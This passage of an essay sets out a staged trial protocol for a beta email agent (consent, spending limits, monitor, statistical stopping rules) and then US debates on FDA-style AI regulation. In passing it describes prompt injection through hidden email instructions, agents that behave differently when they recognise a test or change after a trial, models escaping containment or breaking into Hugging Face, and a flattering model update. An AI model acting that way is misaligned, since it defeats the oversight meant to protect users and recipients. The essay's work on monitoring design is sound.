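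| 5. Wider trial | 10,000 for three months | The same | Does the rate hold among more typical users and after updates? |

Medical researchers already use silent running, in which a system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. It is the second of five steps in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classifies 8,532 registered studies. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends it before controlled studies in clinics. For an email agent, silent running reveals mistakes without risking a wrong payment. But the agent still reads messages from people who have not agreed to the trial, so even this stage needs an ethics review.

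The company publishes each stage's question and pass mark before the stage begins. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) recommended something similar for health AI, so that developers could not switch to more convenient measures later. After stage 4, the company waits five weeks before admitting more users, because some users will discover an unwanted payment only on their next card statement.

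Participants must be adults with a personal email account who pass a short quiz on the risks and agree to check a weekly list of the agent's actions. The trial excludes work accounts, shared inboxes, and people such as doctors and lawyers whose mail often contains other people's secrets. It also excludes anyone who is involved in a lawsuit or buying a house, because one misdirected email could be very expensive. In stage 5, the company reserves a third of the places for people who are not confident with computers, since enthusiasts may be better at spotting trouble.

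### Limits on money and irreversible actions

In stages 4 and 5, the agent may pay businesses the user has paid before, up to $20 at a time and $50 a month. It may write to the user's existing contacts, and the email system holds each message for an hour so that the user can cancel it. The user has to approve any other payment or message. The agent may not permanently delete anything.

These limits are looser than some official advice. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists sending messages and making payments among the irreversible actions that should need human approval. The one-hour hold and the small sums are a compromise, because a trial that required approval for every action would never show how the agent behaves alone.

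The agent must not be able to change its own limits. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends routing an agent's actions through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 that works this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorizes a maximum bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond the agent's authority. Instructing the agent not to overspend would be a much weaker safeguard, because an attacker might get the agent to ignore the instruction.

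User approval is also less reliable than it sounds. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within a second is probably not reading. In stage 3, the company also plants a few bad proposals, which the agent cannot carry out even if users approve them. If users approve more than one in ten, the company cannot treat approval as a safeguard in the trial.

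### A one-page consent text

> **Would you like to help test an unfinished email agent?**
>
> We want to learn whether this agent can handle email and small payments safely. It is experimental, and we do not know how often it makes serious mistakes. The test lasts one month.
>
> The agent might send a message you did not want to send, reveal private information or pay the wrong amount. Criminals might hide instructions in an email to turn it against you. In our latest test, they succeeded in [number] of [number] attempts. There may also be risks that nobody has thought of.
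>
> The agent may save you time, but we cannot promise that. Ordinary email filters and automatic bill payments are alternatives.
>
> We record everything the agent does and keep the records for a year. An independent monitor can read them, including emails other people sent you. We will sometimes show you a deliberately bad proposal to see whether people notice.
>
> If the agent makes a payment you did not authorize, we will refund it within five working days. For any other loss, contact the monitor. You keep all your legal rights, including the right to sue us.
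>
> Taking part is free and voluntary. You can leave at any time by pressing "Stop", and this will not affect your other services. If we discover a serious new risk, we will tell you within a day.
>
> Questions or complaints: [monitor's name and telephone number]
>
> ☐ I want to take part.
>
> ☐ The company may also use my records to train its models. (You can take part without ticking this box.)

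Both boxes start unchecked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for consent through a deliberate action, with no pre-checked boxes, and for separate choices about different uses of data.

### The monitor, and complaints from non-users

The monitor is a panel of a statistician, a security specialist and a representative of non-users. The company pays them a fixed fee in advance, so they lose no money by stopping the trial. They also get a live copy of the logs, which neither the company nor the agent can edit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of continuing visibility and criticizes the EU AI Act for relying largely on reports written before a product reaches the market. A drug trial's committee usually only recommends a halt, but this panel can switch the agent off, because pausing an email agent does little harm and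 leaving it running during a week of debate could do a lot.

The agent labels every message as written by an AI and includes a link for complaints. Recipients can use the link to report harm or to stop the agent from messaging them again on behalf of any user. Reports go to the monitor, and the company must supply the matching log within two days. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also recommends linking complaints to logs, since a complaint rarely shows what went wrong inside the agent.

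Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, discuss who should run such a channel. A company can fix its own product quickly but may ignore complaints, while an outside body is independent but has no control over the product. Giving the monitor both the complaints and the power to switch off the agent avoids much of this problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues also stress the need to analyze reports together. They know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from a US database of consumer finance complaints, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. The US vaccine reporting system is used to look for side effects that are reported unusually often, and several have been discovered this way.

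To interpret the number of reports, the monitor has to know how many people used the agent, and for how long. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) names better data on exposure as one of the main things AI monitoring needs. With these data, the monitor can check whether some users are harmed more often than others. Suppose people over 65 make up 10% of participants but file 20% of the reports. They might simply report harm more readily. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to allow for this. If older people file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful incident as participants overall, their true risk is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average.

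### Which updates restart a stage

The protocol adapts the US device rules, which require approval for significant changes and a five-day notice for smaller ones. DiMe, a digital medicine group, also lists changes that can wait for the annual report because they don't affect safety, participants' rights or the soundness of the study.

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, new tool, higher spending limit or fewer approvals | Repeat stage 1, then restart the current stage |
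| Revised instructions or an urgent safety fix | Repeat the attack tests and notify the monitor within five days; the stage continues unless the monitor objects |
| Changes to appearance or spelling | List in the monthly report |

IMDA similarly distinguishes model updates from small changes to instructions, but warns that small changes can have large effects in complex systems. The monitor can therefore move any change to a stricter category.

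A restart could also let a company whose agent had caused three serious events clear that count by releasing a new model. Under this protocol, a restart therefore cancels the agent's accumulated trouble-free time but keeps its serious events on the count, unless the monitor agrees that the update fixed their cause.

### Working out the stopping rule

A serious event is an irreversible action that the user did not authorize, such as delivering a confidential email to the wrong person, even if an attack caused it. If the user cancels the email during the one-hour hold, the monitor records a near miss. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely track them.

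The trial's limit is one serious event per 1,000 user-months, where a user-month is one person using the agent for one month. This limit is a value judgment, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists how much risk to accept among the field's unsolved problems. The limit might be tolerable for informed volunteers, but a general release would need a much lower one, because at this rate a million users would have 1,000 serious events a month.

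An agent at exactly the accepted rate will not cause exactly one event in every 1,000 user-months. If events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of *k* events when the expected number is λ:

P(*k*) = e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

For an agent at the accepted rate, λ = 1. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 events are 0.368, 0.368, 0.184 and 0.061, which add up to 0.981, so the chance of four or more is 1.9%. For an agent five times worse, λ = 5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.007, 0.034, 0.084 and 0.140, which add up to 0.265, so the chance of four or more is 73.5%.

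| Stop at | Agent at the accepted rate | Twice as bad | Five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events | 26% | 59% | 96% |
| 3 events | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 events | 2% | 14% | 73% |
| 5 events | 0.4% | 5% | 56% |

A lower threshold catches more bad agents but also stops more acceptable ones. A needless stop delays the company by a few weeks, but an agent with five times the accepted rate of serious events would cause about 150 of them instead of 30 if it completed stage 5. The protocol therefore uses two thresholds. After the third event, the company admits nobody new while the monitor investigates, and after the fourth it switches the agent off.

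No threshold in the table reliably catches an agent that is only twice as bad without also stopping many acceptable ones. More data would help. With 3,000 user-months and a threshold of eight, the chance of a wrongful stop is 1.2% and the chance of catching an agent five times as bad is 98%. But that agent could then cause eight serious events, instead of four, before the company stopped it.

Counting also gives a wrong $15 payment the same weight as a leaked medical letter. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, argues that average error rates hide rare but severe failures in medical AI, and suggests thresholds based on the worst cases. The protocol therefore stops the trial at once after any single event that injures someone, costs more than $1,000 or exposes medical records.

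### A rule for continuous checking

In stage 4 the monitor can check the count every hour without increasing the risk of a false alarm, because the number of events can only rise and the stage has a fixed length. In each month of stage 5, however, 10,000 users generate ten blocks of 1,000 user-months. If the monitor started a new count for each block, the four-event rule would wrongly stop an acceptable agent in about 17% of months.

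The stopping boundaries used in drug trials solve this problem for a planned number of looks at the data. The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) allows any number of looks. The auditor keeps a running score, like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the system is faulty. A high score would be very unlikely if the system were not faulty.

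A simple version for this trial compares an agent at the accepted rate with one five times worse. After *n* serious events in *t* thousand user-months, the score is:

5<sup>*n*</sup> × e<sup>−4*t*</sup>

Each event multiplies the score by five, and trouble-free use gradually lowers it. The company stops the agent if the score reaches 50. If the agent's true event rate is at or below the accepted rate, the chance that the score ever reaches 50 is at most 1 in 50, however often the monitor checks it and however long the trial lasts. Three events in the first 200 user-months would stop the agent, as would five in the first 1,000 or 28 in the first 10,000.

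The score needs five events in 1,000 user-months where the simpler rule needs four, because it allows monitoring to continue indefinitely. It also tends to fall unless the event rate is at least about 2.5 times the accepted rate, so it may never flag an agent with only twice the accepted rate.

Software companies already use related methods in canary testing, where they give a new version to randomly chosen users and watch for errors. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a test that compares the versions' error counts as they arrive, so that developers can withdraw a bad release early. The company could use this test in stage 5 to compare each update with the previous version.

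### What would defeat the protocol

The stopping rule counts only the events that somebody notices and reports. If half of all events go unreported, the expected count of reported events for the agent that is five times worse falls from 5 to 2.5, and the chance of catching it falls from 73.5% to 24%. Automated monitoring alone does not solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

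The monitor can estimate how many near misses go undetected by having reviewers read a random sample of users' logs. Suppose those users reported 10 near misses, the reviewers found 8, and 4 were on both lists. The users reported half of the near misses the reviewers found, which suggests that they reported about half of all near misses and that the true total is about 20. The two lists together contain 14, so both methods missed about six. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both users and reviewers to notice, such as an email that subtly misstates a fact.

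Correlated failures make the Poisson calculation unreliable. Suppose each fault affects ten users at once, and faults occur on average once in 10,000 user-months. The average is still one event per 1,000 user-months, but the chance of wrongly stopping the agent in stage 4 rises from 2% to 9.5%. The chance of catching an agent five times worse falls to 39%, because no fault would occur in most trials of 1,000 user-months. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count one failure that affects many people. This protocol counts each affected user and pauses every copy of the agent if several take the same unusual action within an hour.

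Attackers who wait until the agent has many users are harder to deal with. With 1,000 users and a monthly limit of $50 each, a perfect attack could take at most $50,000 a month, but with a million users it could take $50 million. The company can reward people who break the agent during the trial, but it cannot match $50 million. It should therefore raise the spending limit more slowly than it adds users, and keep the monitor running after the trial.

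Finally, an agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test, as Rao, Keller and colleagues warn in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. This risk is greatest in stage 1, because an invented inbox may look artificial. The monitor can compare how often the checkpoint blocks a forbidden action in each stage. If the agent attempts a forbidden action once in every 10,000 tasks with invented inboxes but once in every 1,000 with real users, the company cannot rely on stage 1 to judge the next update.

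This comparison would not detect an agent that behaved well throughout the trial and changed afterwards. If the company kept the checkpoint in place after the trial, it would still limit what such an agent could spend.

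## Should such rules be compulsory?

No US law would require a company to run the email agent trial described above. A rival could offer a similar agent to everyone on the first day and sign up customers the careful company had not yet admitted. A compulsory rule would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covered.

A law could require trials for new agents, as the IND rules do for drugs, or go further and require approval before sale. American politicians have mostly argued about approval, which they call an "FDA for AI". They have worried mainly about catastrophes caused by the most powerful models, so only some of their arguments apply to smaller errors, such as a beta agent paying the wrong bill.

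### The case for a gatekeeper

On a podcast in October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI products. According to iFeng's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that a company cannot sell a new drug until it has persuaded the FDA, which costs around a billion dollars, and he thinks AI companies should face at least that requirement. He guessed that the situation would become much worse within a year or two. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he wants developers to prove that a product is safe before they release it, but he does not expect or want AI development to stop.

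His proposal would put the burden of proof on the company, as the IND rules do for a drug's sponsor. But the regulator would have to specify what evidence is enough, and Carpenter and Ezell doubted that anyone could yet do that for catastrophic risks.

The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of large technology companies. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who observed that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Companies pay for trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. Merrell had no such reason to keep records, and it learned almost nothing from giving thalidomide to nearly 20,000 Americans. The institute adds that a regulator has the most influence just before a product goes on sale and much less afterwards, as the FDA found with Elevidys.

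The institute also wants companies to show that their products work. An email agent that saves its user ten minutes a week but takes fifteen minutes to check is not worth even a small risk, and a test that only counted accidents would not show this.

The AI Now report takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It concludes that the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the general-purpose models inside them, because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with such a model. By that reasoning, a regulator should start with applications, such as an agent that pays bills. Hinton's proposal and the main federal bills focus instead on the most powerful models.

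### The case against an "FDA for AI"

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, objects mainly to delay. In June 2026 he welcomed a government review of up to 30 days because companies could go through it "without delaying new model releases", according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), published by the conservative site NewsBusters. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so with a 90-day wait before release, the newer model would have been ready before the older one reached the public. A wait would not necessarily slow development, since a company can build the next version in the meantime. But its customers would always be using software about three months old, and the company would hear about faults three months later. A foreign competitor with no waiting period could use the time to win those customers.

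President Trump made a similar argument about China in May, when he put off signing an order on AI testing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. The argument is strongest against a long review of every model and weaker against a rule that limits how many people use an untested agent, because the company could keep developing the agent and testing it on volunteers.

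Requiring approval can also protect large companies from small competitors. A company with billions in revenue could afford Hinton's billion-dollar cost, but a startup could not. AI Now, although sympathetic to the FDA, calls it a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. It also notes that Microsoft lobbied for AI licensing and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate. Support from large companies doesn't prove that licensing is a bad idea, but lawmakers should ask who would be unable to get a license.

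Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call approval for algorithms a "recipe for technological stagnation". Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told the Associated Press that even a voluntary scheme could let the government "weaponize" its discretion against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic.

### What drug approval costs and saves

Economists and doctors have argued about the drawbacks of drug approval since the 1970s. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that after the 1962 amendments many new drugs reached British patients first, and some never reached Americans. One drug available in Britain but not in the United States was practolol, a treatment for heart disease. Doctors later found that it could damage the eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker largely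 withdrew it. Researchers can measure delays by comparing launch dates, but they need other evidence to tell whether the delays harmed patients.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, studied the effects of faster drug review after 1992, when companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. They estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. They derived the benefit from estimates of economic value and did not count deaths. They also compared fast approval with slow approval, so their result doesn't show what would happen with no approval process. For AI, the study suggests that hiring enough reviewers can prevent much of the harm caused by delay. The life-year figures don't carry over, because a three-month wait for a product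 such as an email agent rarely causes deaths.

Approval also lets dangerous products through. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a serious safety problem, defined as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Only three were withdrawn. The first problem typically emerged 4.2 years after approval, far longer than a version of an AI agent stays in use. Problems were more common among drugs with accelerated approval, though these often treat serious diseases and may be riskier for that reason.

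This is good evidence that regulators need to keep monitoring products after approving them. It cannot show how much harm approval prevents, because the study left out all the drugs the FDA rejected. Thalidomide, which injured far fewer babies in the United States than abroad, gives a rough idea of that harm. But the case is famous because it was exceptional, and many of the drugs that fail in phase 3 are useless rather than dangerous.

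Nobody has comparable figures for software, because no country has required approval for general-purpose agents and then measured the results. A government could collect such figures by phasing in a rule. For example, it could apply the rule first to agents that make payments and compare their complaint rates with those of other agents.

### The AIDS activists

The strongest challenge to the FDA's caution came from people with AIDS. In October 1988 more than 1,000 demonstrators from the activist group ACT UP and its allies surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland. They argued that people who would otherwise die within a year or two should be allowed to try unproven drugs, and that giving half of them a placebo was cruel.

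In the main trial of AZT, the first successful AIDS drug, 19 of 137 patients on the placebo died, compared with 1 of 145 on AZT, and the researchers stopped early so that everyone could have the drug. Patients outside the trial had good reason to want it sooner. The FDA eased access to experimental drugs for people who could not join trials, and in 1992 it created accelerated approval, under which it later approved Elevidys.

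Earlier access did not always help. In 1990 the FDA approved AZT for infected people who had no symptoms, after studies suggested it delayed the disease. The longer Concorde trial found no survival benefit from starting early. After three years, 92% of those who had started at once were alive, against 94% of those who had waited, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some activists changed their minds about fast approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, urged the FDA not to approve the new drug saquinavir without a large trial, arguing that patients needed to know which drugs worked. Other activists disagreed. The FDA approved saquinavir in 1995 and a stronger drug of the same type a few months later, and US deaths from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

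The activists had a strong claim to early access because they had a fatal disease and no good alternative, and they bore most of the risk themselves. A person who wants an agent to sort email has no such need, and the agent may harm the people it writes to. The nearest case in AI is a defender who needs a restricted model to stop an attack, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. An AI law could copy expanded access for such emergencies without giving everyone the model.

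The activists also tried to change trials rather than simply get rid of them. They learned the science, won seats on research committees and helped to design trials that patients were willing to join. Beta users have no similar role at AI companies.

### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

For a few weeks in 2026, the White House seemed to be considering approval regulation. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April had alarmed officials. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which risky models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

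The draft that followed was milder, proposing a voluntary review of up to 90 days, but some of the president's allies thought even that went too far. Trump called off the signing on May 21. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that he did so after Sacks urged him to reconsider.

Trump signed the final order on June 2. It invites companies to give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and directs agencies to develop a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. Sacks said it covers only large advances in those abilities, such as Mythos, not routine updates. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, the order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting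 requirement".

The FDA has the same 30 days to review an IND, but it can forbid the trial. Under the executive order, a company can decline the review, or accept it and release its model whatever the testers find. A voluntary review can still be useful. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for only 22 days before release and found a fault that OpenAI fixed.

After the order, the government could still restrict models, and it restricted two of Anthropic's later that month. Companies had no license to apply for and no published standard to meet, but they could still lose permission to serve some of their customers. A licensing law with clear criteria might have been easier for Anthropic to plan around.

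Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Senator Josh Hawley supported its aims but wanted to make testing mandatory. The bill he wrote with Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems and would require developers to take part.

### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

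Under the bill, a developer's duties increase with its size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must hire a licensed private verifier who can access their unredacted records at any time.

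The verifier decides whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, adequate precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to the FDA's test for drugs. But a verifier cannot itself block a model. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before their release.

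Anthropic circulated a draft of its own, which Politico published in October. The table compares the proposals with the June order and the rules for drug trials. The table's account of Anthropic's draft comes from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | Outside check | Who can stop the product | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Voluntary government tests, up to 30 days | Nobody, under the order | Not applicable |
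| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier, for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days by a renewable final order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, with no license | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes |
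| US drug trials | FDA and ethics board, before the trial | FDA | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge it |

Both AI proposals make the government prove the danger, the reverse of what Hinton wants. Anthropic's draft makes the danger harder to prove. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

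Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic also had reason to fear officials with wide discretion, because two of its models had just been restricted, and a court is a sensible protection against abuse. But an agent could do its damage before an emergency court case is decided. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and gives the developer a quick hearing afterwards, at which the government must justify the order. Anthropic defended its draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), but promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

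Industry objected to the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Others doubt that the government could carry out the bill, a complaint made in the title of *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. The bill is less flexible about which models it covers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could escape the law.

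None of this would do much about ordinary beta agents. If an agent wrongly spent $100 for each of a million users, the $100 million loss would be a tenth of the threshold for catastrophic damage, and it would probably not count as a single incident. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, but it would preserve state laws on how people use AI. So a state could probably still require trials for agents that handle money, though companies might challenge such a law in court.

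LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Eleven other or related AI measures had advanced further that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Liability and reporting instead of a veto

Governments can put pressure on companies even if they can't block products. For example, they could leave staged release voluntary and hold companies liable for the harm their agents cause. Officials wouldn't have to judge an agent before anyone has used it, and liability would apply to new kinds of agents as soon as they appear. A company that expects to pay for every wrong purchase its agent makes also has a reason to run a small pilot first.

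Liability works only if victims know who harmed them, can prove it and have lost enough to make suing worthwhile. If an agent wrongly spends $40 for each of 50,000 users, they lose $2 million together, yet no single user would hire a lawyer over $40. Thalidomide's American survivors lacked the records they needed as proof, and the operator of an OpenClaw agent may be impossible to find. Terms of use like Anthropic's and OpenAI's also limit what companies owe, unless the law forbids it.

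Compulsory incident reporting makes some of these cases easier to prove, because a report shows what the company knew and when. California already requires it for the most serious incidents. Reporting helps other companies only if they can read the reports.

Insurance could add a private check. If a law required agents' makers to insure against injuries to third parties, insurers would want to see test results before setting a price. AI Now notes that health insurers already provide a second check on poor drugs by refusing to pay for them. Insurers are good at pricing frequent, small losses such as mistaken payments, but they have little data for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

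### The constitutional objection

Software is partly a form of expression, so a rule against releasing it may violate the First Amendment. In a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle, a federal court treated the source code as speech and objected to an export license requirement. The case ended without a Supreme Court ruling. Mark and Scher, who work for organizations concerned with AI risk, write in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it protects more than that, they expect courts to allow an approval requirement with proper procedures. Congress would need to pass a law first, because courts do not let agencies claim such broad power without clear permission.

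A limit on what a beta agent may buy is much less open to a free speech objection than a ban on publishing a model. The objection would be strongest for free software such as OpenClaw, whose developers mainly publish code.

### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute depends on which harms people have in mind. Sacks and other opponents of licensing worry about delaying useful software, and a company can fix most faults in such software with an update. Hinton worries about disasters that nobody can undo. Both can be right about their own examples. Liability may be enough for an agent that only makes small purchases, because a bank can refund a mistaken payment. But if an agent sends a confidential letter to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure. A law could require trials only for agents whose actions are hard to reverse, and leave the rest to ordinary consumer law.

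The two sides also disagree about whether companies stop risky releases in time. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports those who trust companies, and its release of the flattering GPT-4o update supports the skeptics. But the public record is lopsided, because a company can announce that it cancelled a risky model, while outsiders may never see the worrying results for a model it released anyway. Competitive pressure is the best reason for a common rule, because it affects even well-intentioned companies.

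Finally, a veto depends on the regulator's ability to judge the tests. A regulator would have struggled to decide which of the conflicting test results for GPT-6 Astra to believe. Trial rules for an agent would be easier for officials to apply. They would need to check that a company had limited its first group of users, written down when it would stop the trial and kept honest records, and then count the wrong payments. They would not need to predict what the model might do with a billion people using it.
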